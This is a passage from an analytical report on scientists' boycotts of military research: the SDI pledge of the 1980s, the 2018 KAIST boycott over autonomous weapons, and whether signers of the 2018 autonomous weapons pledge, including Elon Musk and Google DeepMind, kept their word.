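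The deepest cuts in the table came in the next two budgets, after thousands of scientists had signed. That timing is consistent with an effect, but the percentages partly reflect how much the administration asked for. Its requests rose from $1.8 billion to $4.8 billion in two years, and GAO called them "unrealistic and overly optimistic". The 1989 cut looks mild largely because the administration had scaled back its request. In early 1987 it planned to request $6.3 billion for 1989, according to Hale, but it ended up requesting $4.5 billion.

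SDI also received more money than the Pentagon had planned to spend on missile defence before Reagan's speech. The earlier plan was about $2.2 billion for 1987, according to Physics Today. Even after the largest cut in the table, SDI got almost 50% more than that. Congress was limiting the programme's rapid growth, though the boycott's supporters sometimes wrote as if it were closing the programme down.

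### What people in Washington said

SDI officials publicly denied that the boycott mattered. Ionson told the Los Angeles Times that it would have no impact "whatsoever", and a spokesman told Nadis in 1987 that there had been "absolutely no impact". They would probably have said this even if the boycott had mattered.

Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran the whole programme, was more candid. In autumn 1985 he said there were "only a few diehards left" who opposed SDI. A year later he told an interviewer that "we're losing a little bit" and complained that opponents were signing people up, which was "having a lot of impact". This is the best evidence that the boycott had an effect, because he had good reason to play it down. But he may not have meant only the pledge to refuse money, since by then laboratory scientists had also been collecting signatures for their letter to Congress.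 He said that he would have liked many of these people on his side, which is a worry about SDI's standing, and he did not say that he couldn't fill jobs.

People in Congress credited the scientists but rarely singled out the refusal. An aide who worked on SDI told Nadis that support for it had become very thin. He couldn't say how much of that was due to the boycott, "but it all adds up". A Senate aide said that the scientists who refused to work on SDI, together with those who worked on it but had serious concerns, gave Congress a sense that the programme had been oversold. Nadis also reported that some aides, whom he didn't name, considered the boycott the biggest thing so far in the debate.

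Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana said he knew of no recent programme that had provoked such an outpouring of concern from scientists and engineers, who "tore the veil of hype" from SDI. But he already agreed with them, and his staff had helped write a report in early 1986 that found nothing to justify official claims of "incredible" progress. The report drew on interviews with more than 75 people involved in SDI work, so some of the most damaging evidence came from people who had accepted SDI funding.

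Kogut told Nadis that the organisers regularly briefed members of Congress, and somebody read the pledge into the Congressional Record. The organisers had much less reach outside Washington. When Gronlund spoke to almost 300 peace activists in Texas, fewer than half had heard of the boycott. In January 1985, 62% of Americans told CBS News and the New York Times that a Star Wars system could work, and in November, after the pledge had spread to dozens of campuses, 58% still thought so. Any influence the boycott had on Congress therefore probably didn't come through voters.

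The campaign may have had more success in denying SDI the universities' prestige. The presidents of MIT and Caltech both insisted that a researcher's grant did not mean the university endorsed the programme. But Gray's protest at MIT came while the organisers were still collecting their first signatures, so the pledge can't have done much to prompt it. SDI officials also became wary of physicists. At the APS meeting in Washington in April 1986, Worden arrived late at a morning session and left early, and neither official due to speak that evening turned up. Worden said the evening session had looked like "an occasion to beat up on SDI". Ionson had once told researchers that their participation would impress Congress, but according to Charles, he later called it "absolute garbage" that his branch existed partly to win support on campus.

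### Could Congress have learned this without a boycott?

The poll for the Union of Concerned Scientists, published in March 1986, gave lawmakers direct evidence that physicists disliked SDI. The union opposed the programme, but it hired a professional polling company, which interviewed randomly chosen physicists for about 25 minutes each. They thought by 54% to 29% that SDI was a step in the wrong direction, and by 83% to 11% that the Soviet Union would find ways round any system that worked against existing weapons. Opposition was strongest among those who said they knew most about SDI, and it was hard to dismiss as dislike of Reagan, since 47% approved of his performance.

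Many of the same physicists held more moderate views than the pledge expressed. In the poll, most opposed deployment, but they were almost evenly split on testing, and more than three-quarters supported basic laboratory research. Congress ended up close to that position, continuing to fund research while pressing for limits on testing and resisting early deployment. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that negotiators from the two chambers held SDI's growth to 3% for 1989 and required the program to spend much of the money on long-term research instead of near-term weapons. The pledge's signers had refused to do that long-term research. If physicists influenced Congress, the views in the poll seem to have had more effect than the pledge.

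There is only a little evidence that turning down money impressed people more than a poll could. After Wright's talk in Philadelphia, a man told him that hearing about scientists who refused the money had really convinced him. Wright admitted he didn't know how many others felt that way, and no member of Congress seems to have said the same.

The signers' technical argument also had a weakness, because discrediting Reagan's promise did not discredit everything SDI was doing. They mainly argued that nobody could build a shield reliable enough to protect the population, and SDI's officials increasingly answered that they weren't trying to. Worden complained to Physics Today about the "misconception" that the aim was a perfect defence, and argued in the physicists' own newsletter that a partial one could deter an attack by making it militarily useless. The signers also objected to partial defences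 in their pledge, but on strategic grounds, where physicists had less authority.

The study *Discursive Choices* helps explain why the campaign took this form. It describes scientists moving back and forth between science and politics. They challenged how universities and the military worked together, but in terms that kept their identity as scientists compatible with existing institutions. The study argues more broadly that a way of speaking can both help and limit people, which seems right here. Speaking as technical experts got the physicists a hearing, but it also tied them to the question of feasibility, which officials could avoid by changing the goal. The study is about how scientists argued, so it can't settle whether they changed the budget.

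### What else was pushing the budget down?

Expert reports gave lawmakers another reason to hold back. In September 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, published a study that two congressional committees had requested. The study team wrote in the Forum on Physics and Society newsletter that no defence could protect nearly all Americans if the Soviet Union was set on destroying their cities, although available technology could protect some missile silos. One of the options they set out was to research advanced defences with much less money and no early decision to deploy. Congress moved roughly towards that option. In May 1986, 49 senators, nine of them Republicans, signed a letter objecting that SDI's budget had grown faster than its technology and that the programme was rushing towards a development decision in the early 1990s.

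In April 1987 the American Physical Society published its own study of directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and particle beams. A panel of physicists led by Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories concluded that it would take at least ten years of intensive research just to find out whether such weapons could provide an effective defence. This finding was especially awkward for SDI because it came from the physicists' professional body rather than from protesters. Gwynne observed in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that people nevertheless read the study politically. Yoo reported in *Weinberger's Office Delays SDI Report* that several prominent physicists accused Weinberger's office of delaying the study for political reasons.

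The study can't explain the early cuts, because it appeared six months after Congress passed the 1987 budget, in which directed-energy weapons accounted for nearly half the shortfall. It could have influenced the 1988 budget, but that would not have been an effect of the boycott, because the panel was well under way by July 1985, when the pledge was new.

Congress also had budgetary reasons to cut SDI. When a Senate committee cut the 1987 request, its members cited budget constraints as well as growing doubts about whether SDI would work, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). SDI was also competing with other weapons programmes for money. It took 4% of the Pentagon's research budget in 1984 and 9% in 1987, and the administration planned to raise its share to 23% by 1992, while the total would barely grow. Hale warned that other research programmes would shrink as a result. A senator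 could therefore vote against SDI's growth to protect a project in his own state, without any influence from physicists. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that by 1989 lawmakers increasingly saw SDI as a source of money for more popular defence programmes.

Some members of Congress also objected to SDI on arms control grounds. Scribner listed among their motives both doubts about the technology and anger that the administration had reinterpreted the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to allow more testing of new kinds of defence. In the November 1986 elections, avowed opponents of SDI unseated some of its supporters in Congress. Some conservatives, by contrast, wanted faster deployment. Senator Dan Quayle and others told Reagan that ten more years of studying a distant system was "not politically sustainable" and wanted something simpler to deploy soon.

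As the Soviet threat receded, President Bush narrowed SDI's goal in January 1991 to stopping accidental launches and limited attacks. Later that year Congress kept space-based interceptors out of the first planned deployments. In May 1993 President Clinton's Defense Secretary, Les Aspin, announced "the end of the Star Wars era" and renamed the organisation running SDI. By then the programme had cost about $30 billion, including the Energy Department's share. But the renamed organisation continued to work on defences against shorter-range missiles. Its budget fell to $2.8 billion in 1994 but reached $7.8 billion in 2002, according to the Missile Defense Agency.

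### How much could the boycott have cost SDI?

The 1985 cut, which Congress made before any scientist had signed, helps set a rough upper limit on the boycott's effect. If Congress had cut the 1987 request by the same 21%, SDI would have received about $3.8 billion instead of $3.2 billion, a difference of about $0.6 billion. Some of that extra cut would surely have happened anyway, because the request had grown so much and money was tight. The boycott can be credited with only part of the rest, because the Office of Technology Assessment, the senators' staff, the poll and the laboratory scientists' letter also contributed.

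This suggests that the boycott by itself probably reduced SDI's funding by at most the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the reduction could have been close to nothing. The effect could also have been larger, since Congress might have become more generous if physicists had kept quiet, as Ionson hoped it would when he went looking for prestigious names. Abrahamson's complaint and the aides' comments suggest the boycott had some effect. The case would be much stronger if a lawmaker who had supported full funding had changed sides and cited the refusal. SDI's appropriation still rose every year from 1985 to 1989.

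## What did the boycott of KAIST achieve?

The researchers who boycotted KAIST in April 2018 got its president to promise publicly, within about a day, that the university would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control", and they ended the boycott within a week. There is no good evidence that the promise changed what anyone at KAIST was working on, and the university's military research has grown considerably since.

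### How the boycott began

KAIST is a state-run science university in Daejeon. In October 2017 it agreed to set up a defence AI centre with Hanwha Systems, the defence electronics arm of the Hanwha conglomerate, according to KAIST's *History of Institute for Security Convergence*. The centre opened on 20 February 2018. Jun (2018), in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, reported that 25 KAIST researchers would take part. A Hanwha official said the company hoped to finish four tasks by the end of the year: a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system and object tracking.

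None of these is a weapon in itself, although a command system or tracking software could become part of one. The rest of Jun's article was more alarming. It described the partners as "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms" and explained that such arms would find and eliminate targets without human control. Jun gave missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters as general examples, but did not write that KAIST would build them.

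Others soon overlooked that distinction. Meyer (2018), in *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University*, wrote in Fortune that the project reportedly aimed to create software for all three by the end of 2018. The boycott's organisers later joined two of Jun's phrases in a press release, which made it appear that KAIST itself was developing weapons that would kill without human control. Still, they had some reason to be suspicious. Park (2018), in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, noted that Hanwha Systems' chief executive had said the company would combine AI with existing "weapons systems".

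Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales who had organised earlier open letters against autonomous weapons, began asking KAIST about the centre in early March. On 5 March the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) also wrote to South Korea's foreign minister, copying KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, to ask whether anyone planned to weaponise these systems. Berkeley AI researcher Stuart Russell said that, as far as he knew, KAIST answered neither Walsh nor the campaign. According to Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, Walsh waited two weeks and then proposed a boycott. In the meantime KAIST signed a cooperation agreement with the South Korean army.

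### What the signers threatened

The organisers released their letter on 4 April, five days before a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. By their final count, 56 people from 30 countries signed it, though people usually cite 50 signers. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers.

The signers said they would boycott "all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control (reproduced in Conn, 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*). For example, they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it.

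KAIST could meet the boycotters' terms with one sentence from its president. They did not require KAIST to close the centre or stop working with Hanwha, and they did not ask for inspections or say how much human control would be meaningful. They also urged KAIST to use AI to improve lives, but didn't make that a condition.

### Why threaten a university's collaborations?

None of the 56 signers was being asked to work at the centre, which already had its researchers, and none was listed at a South Korean institution. If they had only promised never to work on weapons with Hanwha, neither Hanwha nor KAIST would have lost anything.

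The boycott instead threatened KAIST with losses in the rest of its work. KAIST had 60 professors working in AI, according to the background notes published with *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (Walsh, Williams and colleagues, 2018). Many of them presumably valued foreign co-authors, invitations and places to send their students, and they stood to lose some of these over a contract that most of them had nothing to do with. A university president has to weigh such losses against the value of one research centre.

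A boycotter is also harder to replace than a worker, since KAIST could not find a substitute for Hinton's reputation. That helps explain why 56 people got an official answer in a day, while the refusals of thousands of physicists to take SDI money were mostly dismissed.

Boycotting a university puts pressure on people who have done nothing wrong. Ronald Arkin, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, found it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory, as Crowder (2018) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Russell said he normally had misgivings about boycotts but thought this one appropriate because AI researchers had already shown broad agreement against autonomous weapons. That agreement doesn't really answer Arkin's objection, since a KAIST biologist would still have lost collaborators. The boycott ended too soon to do much harm or to test whether the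 signers would keep their word.

A boycott of this kind also works only on a target that wants something from the people boycotting it. Hanwha probably wanted much less from foreign academics than KAIST did. Norway had excluded the Hanwha group from its sovereign wealth fund in 2008 on ethical grounds, because of its cluster munitions, and Hanwha was still a leading arms maker ten years later. (Hanwha Systems said that its parent company made the munitions.)

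A boycott has terms for ending it, so the target can look for the smallest concession that meets them. The SDI signers offered no such terms, so officials could not win them back with a statement.

### What the president promised

Shin said he was "saddened" by the boycott and denied any intention to develop killer robots. Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears* (2018) quotes his main commitment: "KAIST will not conduct any research activities counter to human dignity". He said this included work on autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

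Shin's promise was broader than the signers had demanded, because it covered the whole university and they had asked about only one centre. But he said KAIST had never meant to do what he was promising not to do. The promise also went little further than South Korea's stated position. At a UN meeting in 2015, its government had said it was "wary of fully autonomous weapons systems that remove meaningful human control", as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had reminded the foreign minister in March.

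KAIST also said on 5 April that it would continue its defence research and its work with Hanwha, Park reported. KAIST had removed the announcement of the centre's opening from its website and was now describing Hanwha Systems as an "IT firm".

Shin's account of the centre's work differed from the one Hanwha had given in February.

| Hanwha's list, February 2018 | Shin's list, April 2018 |
|---|---|
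| Command system | Not mentioned |
| Navigation for an unmanned submarine | "Unmanned navigation" |
| Aviation training system | Aviation training system |
| Object tracking | Not mentioned |
| Not mentioned | Efficient logistics |

The two tasks that Shin left out were the closest to finding and attacking targets. If KAIST had dropped them, the boycott would have changed its research. But Park still listed all four after Shin wrote to the signers, though he may have been relying on the February report. It seems more likely that Shin chose the least worrying examples.

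Walsh was not satisfied at first. He said that KAIST had left "some questions unanswered" and that he had been told the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine. These may well have been the four announced tasks, described in more alarming terms. He consulted the other signers, and by 9 April they had called the boycott off, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018).

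### What has KAIST done since?

It is unclear what became of the centre. KAIST's history of its security institute, which runs to 2021, records the agreement that created the centre but no closure or change of name. Nobody seems to have published the results of its four projects, including the submarine navigation software.

KAIST's other military work grew quickly. It signed an agreement with the navy about six weeks after the boycott ended and opened an AI cooperation centre with the army in March 2019. That year it also won a seven-year project to run a Future Defense AI Research Center, and two of its professors received 3.6 billion won (about $3 million) to study groups of unmanned vehicles that operate together, KAIST announced.

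KAIST's later projects involved military machines more directly. In March 2023 it announced a 12.95 billion won project to develop tiny drones and drones that change shape to land on rough ground, both for military use, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST Begins Development of Military Ultra-Small Nano and Transformable Drones*. Two months later the army opened a research centre at the university, as KED Global's *S.Korean Army opens Future & Innovation Research Center at KAIST* (2023) reports. In July 2025 KAIST agreed to set up a centre for autonomous defence systems with the arms company LIG Nex1, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate*. KAIST and LIG Nex1 had agreed on an earlier joint centre on the day the Hanwha centre opened, but the boycotters' letter did not mention it.

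The government has continued to expand KAIST's role. The Korea Times' *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (2026) reports that KAIST will support a planned military centre in Daejeon for agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. In November 2026 the arms procurement agency named KAIST one of three leading institutions for defence AI. Starting in December, these institutions are due to work with smaller companies on prototypes of complete weapon systems, according to Segye Ilbo's *방위사업청, AI 분야 선도연구기관 3곳 지정… KAIST·ETRI·LG AI연구원*.

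Most of this doesn't obviously break Shin's promise, which allowed military research and even AI weapons as long as people kept meaningful control. The most doubtful case is the Intelligent Swarm Center. KAIST's *Centers, Institutes, and Labs* describes the centre's work as platforms for decision-making and collaboration in swarms, "to be applied in defense weapon systems". KAIST can say it has kept its word if a person approves each attack, but probably not if the swarm can choose human targets and strike them without approval. The public description doesn't make clear which is the case.

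### What has Hanwha done since?

Hanwha never made the promise, so nothing it develops alone could break it. Its joint projects with KAIST could, because Shin had promised that KAIST would do no such research with anyone.

KAIST and Hanwha were working together on AI in 2020, and may never have stopped. Lee reported in *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration* that in August of that year Hanwha Systems signed a three-year agreement with KAIST's graduate school of AI, which covered joint research and gave students preference for internships and jobs. In 2023 another Hanwha company, Hanwha Aerospace, opened a laboratory at KAIST to help military unmanned vehicles navigate rough terrain without prior information, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*.

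Two more recent projects are closer to combat. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development* reports that KAIST was among more than ten partners that signed a defence AI agreement with Hanwha Systems in July 2025, and that the first project was a model to interpret the battlefield for air defence. KAIST and Hanwha Systems are also partners in an electronic warfare centre that aims to detect, analyse and rank threats in real time, according to Venture Square's *펀진, 'AI-전자기전 특화연구센터' 개소*. Ranking threats can influence what a commander attacks, but it leaves the decision to the commander.

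Hanwha's own work goes further. Hanwha Systems is developing AI-based naval combat systems, autonomous navigation and "automated engagement", according to The Korea Times' *Hanwha chair calls for stronger defense AI capabilities* (2026). Ko (2026) reports in *Hanwha Aerospace, KAI announce collaboration in defense, aerospace sectors* that Hanwha Aerospace agreed in February 2026 to develop unmanned aircraft with Korea Aerospace Industries. Hanwha Aerospace is also spending 10 trillion won, about $7.5 billion, on the first phase of a data centre for defence AI, according to UA.News' *Hanwha Aerospace builds defense AI data center in South Korea*.

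Hanwha could also work with other universities. In 2019 Hanwha Systems set up a joint AI research centre with Korea University, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems and Korea University Launch Industry-Academic Collaboration*. The centre was not described as a weapons project, but it suggests that losing KAIST would have inconvenienced Hanwha rather than stopped it.

### Did the boycott change conduct or only produce a statement?

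Walsh called the boycott "an overnight success". He told New Atlas that the researchers had privately asked KAIST for assurances more than a month before announcing the boycott, and that KAIST gave them publicly the day after the announcement. This is strong evidence that the boycott produced the assurances. The growth of KAIST's defence work doesn't show that Walsh failed, because his aim was narrower than ending military research. He supported using robots to clear minefields, and he welcomed KAIST's promise to keep meaningful human control over "any AI-based weapon that will be developed".

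Russell was more guarded, telling Hsu that this was the best the signers could hope for "short of repudiating the contract itself", and that many of them wanted to watch KAIST to see whether the statement meant anything. No organised monitoring followed, according to OhmyNews' *전 세계 50여 명 연구자들의 카이스트 보이콧, 약속은 지켜졌나* (2026), a Korean article on whether KAIST kept its promise.

The OhmyNews article concludes that KAIST has neither kept the promise nor broken it, because the university never defined meaningful control. Weapons developers nearly always say that a person makes the final decision, and they can say so even when the person only presses the last button and software does everything else. The article also treats the 2018 centre and today's swarm centre as the same organisation. That would strengthen the case against KAIST, but KAIST's own records don't confirm it.

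The sceptics seem mostly right about KAIST's conduct. KAIST kept its partner and expanded its military research, and there is no public sign that it cancelled a project because of the promise. The promise may have discouraged some proposals that outsiders never heard about. There may also have been nothing to stop, and the signers may have got KAIST to deny a plan that existed mainly in press reports.

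The centre's research plans before and after April 2018 would largely settle this. Walsh's case would be much stronger if KAIST had planned a weapon that could attack without approval and then removed that function, or if it had later turned down such work and cited Shin's promise. If the plans stayed the same, the boycott changed only what KAIST said about them. To find out whether KAIST has kept the promise, an outsider would need to see how its swarm software selects targets and who can stop an attack.

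## Have the signers of the autonomous weapons pledge kept it?

The strongest evidence of a broken promise concerns Elon Musk. In 2026 his companies entered a Pentagon contest for drone-swarm software and agreed to let the US military use their AI model for any lawful purpose. It is very hard to tell whether most of the other signers have kept the pledge, because they don't have to report what they work on. There is little sign that the pledge slowed the development of autonomous weapons or influenced the UN talks about them.

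### From a request to a promise

In July 2015, three years before the pledge, AI researchers released the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at one of the field's main conferences. They argued that autonomous weapons needed no rare materials, so every major army could mass-produce them and terrorists would eventually buy them. They asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" but promised nothing themselves. The closest they came to a promise was writing that most AI researchers "have no interest in building AI weapons".

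Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the institute, told a journalist that the experts were "saying they don't want anything to do with this", according to Stop Killer Robots. That was probably true of most of them, but a signer who later took a job designing such weapons would not have broken her word. Two years later, 116 roboticists and AI researchers, including Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wrote to the United Nations. Morris (2017) pointed out in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons* that the letter was more cautious than its press release, which called for a ban.

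The institute moved from requests to a pledge in 2018. Tegmark announced it in Stockholm on 18 July, at the same annual conference, and described it as AI leaders "shifting from talk to action". Signers promised that they would not take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and would not support others in doing so. Conn counted over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries, while the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* gives 150 companies. Both put the number of individuals at about 2,400. People can still sign, and the Future of Life Institute now lists 5,218 signatures, about twice as many as at launch.

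The 2015 letter has 34,378 signatures, more than six times as many as the pledge, but most of its signers were not specialists. By January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers had signed it, along with more than 17,000 other people. The World Economic Forum describes the pledge's 2,400 individual signers as working in AI and robotics. If that's right, the pledge had about four-fifths as many specialists at its launch as the letter had after six months, so the gap in total signatures may not mean that people are much more willing to sign a request than a promise. Some of the specialists may have felt strongly enough to bind themselves. But if most AI researchers had no interest in building weapons, as the 2015 signers wrote, most of them gave up very little by signing the pledge.

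### What counts as support?

In the launch announcement, Conn defined autonomous weapons as campaigners usually do, as weapons that kill without a person making the final decision. She excluded the drones of the time, which people controlled, and systems that only defend against other weapons. Under her definition, a signer could work on anti-missile guns without breaking the pledge, but neither exclusion appears in the text that people signed.

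Under this definition, signers can work on most drone navigation. Neros, a Californian start-up, makes an attack drone that can fly itself to an "operator-selected target" when it loses contact with its operator, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). Because a person has chosen the target, a signer could build this drone without breaking the promise. She could also write software that recognises soldiers in a video feed, as long as a person approves each strike.

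Human approval may be a single step in the software, which the buyer can remove. An engineer could then do nearly all the work for an autonomous weapon without making one. The organisers presumably included "support" to cover this kind of help, since anyone who builds the whole weapon is already participating. Taken literally, though, "support" would cover so much ordinary computing work that few AI researchers could keep the promise.

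On a fairer reading, a signer supports an autonomous weapon if she knows, or should expect, that her work will go into one, and if she could have withheld the work or attached conditions. She would then break the pledge by selling a target recogniser to an army that plans to stop requiring human approval, but not by publishing a general method for recognising objects.

Conditions on use matter most when a company sells an army a general AI model, which could help with anything from payroll to targeting. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists a rule against using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". A seller with such a rule can reasonably claim to have kept the promise. However, an army might break the rule without the seller knowing, and the word "direct" may not cover using the model to design a weapon.

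A seller that permits every lawful use has a much weaker claim to have kept the pledge. The signers made their promise because no laws prohibited these weapons. There is still no specific law against them, although A News notes that the general laws of war apply. A licence for all lawful uses therefore permits much of what the signers promised not to support.

It is also unclear whom an organisation's signature binds. University College London signed, but the pledge's text doesn't indicate whether this committed every professor there or only the university's management. Google already owned DeepMind when DeepMind signed, but Google was not among the organisations Conn named. If a company that signed is sold, the new owner has promised nothing and could presumably drop the policy, since the pledge is not a contract. The honest course would be to announce the change and take the company's name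 off the list, so that it doesn't keep getting credit for a promise it no longer follows.

The pledge has no expiry date, monitoring, penalty or terms for withdrawing. A researcher who signed in 2018 and decided after Russia's invasion of Ukraine that democracies needed autonomous weapons would have to decide for herself how to withdraw.

### Musk's companies and the drone swarms

On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million prize contest for software that would turn a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for a fleet of drones. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), one official said the software would "directly impact the lethality" of these drones. A general called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing.

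A month later, Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that Musk's SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI had entered the contest. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify the report or get a response from either company, according to LexisNexis' *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*. In April, a Bloomberg article reproduced in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* reported that the Pentagon had picked xAI to compete. The contest was due to last six months, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have announced a winner.

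Tangermann, in *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, contrasted SpaceX's entry with Musk's signatures of 2017 and 2018 and wrote that he was now looking to develop "killer drones". This goes a little further than the evidence, because software that passes on a person's orders is not an autonomous weapon under Conn's definition, even if the drones are armed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic, another AI company, also applied. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon because it wanted to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons, and it judged its bid consistent with that position.

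However, the contest's later phases go well beyond passing on orders and include target acquisition and engagement, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) explains that, under the Pentagon's guidance, the software may eventually have to run without a connection to the cloud, and that enemy jamming could cut it off from any human. If the drones then attack only targets that an operator has already chosen, a person has made the decision, but if they can choose new people to attack, xAI has helped to build what Musk promised not to support.

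Musk signed as an individual, but his promise also covers what he does through companies he controls. He doesn't seem to have explained how he reconciles the pledge with the contest. The nearest thing to an explanation is an earlier talk at the West Point military academy, which Defence Connect's *Drones in, humans out* quotes. He said that "when you're making military drones, you are making Terminators", and that people should try to minimise that risk. But he also thought that armies were "somewhat forced" to put AI on the drone itself, because distant AI can't control it as well, and he recommended that the United States invest in drones.

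Musk then described a drone that someone sends into an area with a description of enemy equipment, which the drone finds and destroys. Such a drone could kill people even though it targets machines, because tanks usually have crews.

The stronger evidence against Musk is the licence for Grok, xAI's general AI model. In February 2026 xAI agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems for "all lawful use", according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Anthropic had refused similar terms, partly because it insisted on ruling out the development of fully autonomous weapons. xAI must have known that the wording covered such weapons, since the dispute was partly about them. It did not respond to Axios. OpenAI later reached its own agreement with a rule against directing autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon would accept some limits.

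Grok may already have been used to help choose targets. Hunter's *Grok AI and the New Era of AI-Enabled Warfare* describes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, about Maven, a military system for targeting and planning. Stanley reportedly called Grok a crucial part of Maven and said the system had enabled American forces to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours.

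Hunter concludes that Grok helped to fire the missiles, but the statement he quotes credits Maven, which also used Anthropic's model. Stanley was also trying to protect xAI's data centres from an environmental lawsuit, so he had a reason to stress how much the military needed them. People may have approved every strike. Reports had linked the system to a strike that hit a school, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a person had made the final decision in that strike.

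Musk's satellites are weaker evidence of a broken pledge. SpaceX sells the government a military network called Starshield that can track targets, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). An army can also use that tracking data for weapons that people aim.

Whether Musk has broken the promise is therefore disputed, but the stronger case is that he has. To defend the Grok licence, he would have to argue that supplying a model for autonomous weapons work doesn't count as support until somebody uses it that way. That is a very generous reading of a promise to hold himself "to a high standard".

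### Google DeepMind and its founders

DeepMind signed as an organisation, and *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* (Meyer, 2018) reported that its co-founders signed too. The World Economic Forum also listed Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google AI. Google applied for the same Pentagon drone-swarm contest and was selected, but withdrew on 11 February 2026. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg saw records showing that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review.

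If Google really withdrew because of the review, this is the closest thing to a documented refusal by a company with ties to the pledge. But Bloomberg's account doesn't connect the review to the pledge or to DeepMind's leaders. Google had also bid before withdrawing.

In April, Google let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*. That wording raises the same problem as xAI's licence, because DeepMind develops Gemini. Google responds that AI should not be used for autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". This is weaker than the pledge, under which no machine should ever decide to kill. Even a promise by Google to respect that weaker standard would depend on what the military considers appropriate.

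Whether DeepMind and its head, Demis Hassabis, have kept the pledge is therefore also disputed, although Google's management may have made the decision over his objections. Suleyman has left Google, so its contracts are not evidence of whether he has kept the pledge.

### The other signers

Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of mobile robots, was one of the few signers whose products an army could plausibly arm. Its co-founder Ryan Gariepy said at the launch that he hoped governments would invest in useful machines instead of "systems whose sole use is the deployment of lethal force". His objection is narrower than the pledge, because it doesn't cover a robot that can carry either a camera or a gun. To tell whether Clearpath has kept its promise, an investigator would need to know which armed forces bought its robots and what they attached to them.

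Among the academics, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Toby Walsh and Anca Dragan all signed, and Walsh helped to organise the pledge. Their public opposition in 2018 is good evidence of what they intended but doesn't show what they did afterwards. An investigator would have to look at their grants, consulting work and company shares. Walsh probably has the most to lose from breaking the pledge, since he has spent years asking other people to refuse work on autonomous weapons.

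Some signers, such as the European Association for AI and the Swedish AI Society, are professional societies that don't build weapons, so they have probably kept the pledge without having to refuse anything.

| Signer | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Disputed, probably broken | xAI licensed Grok for all lawful military use and entered the swarm contest with SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis | Disputed | Google left the contest but licensed Gemini for any lawful government purpose |
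| Jeff Dean | Disputed | He signed as a Google research leader, but his part in its military decisions is unclear |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Unknown | He has left Google, and his signature doesn't establish his later conduct |
| Clearpath Robotics | Unknown | The answer depends on what its customers do with general-purpose robots |
| Russell, Bengio, Walsh, Dragan | Unknown | Their opposition in 2018 is evidence of intention only |
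| University College London | Unknown | It is unclear whether its signature covers its researchers |
| European Association for AI, Swedish AI Society | Probably kept | They don't build weapons |

These signers are mostly famous, so they give a distorted picture of the whole list. Journalists watch Musk and Google closely, so a breach by either is likely to be reported. A small software supplier among the 160 organisations could sell target recognition to an army for years without anyone remembering that it had signed.

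### What have armies built since 2018?

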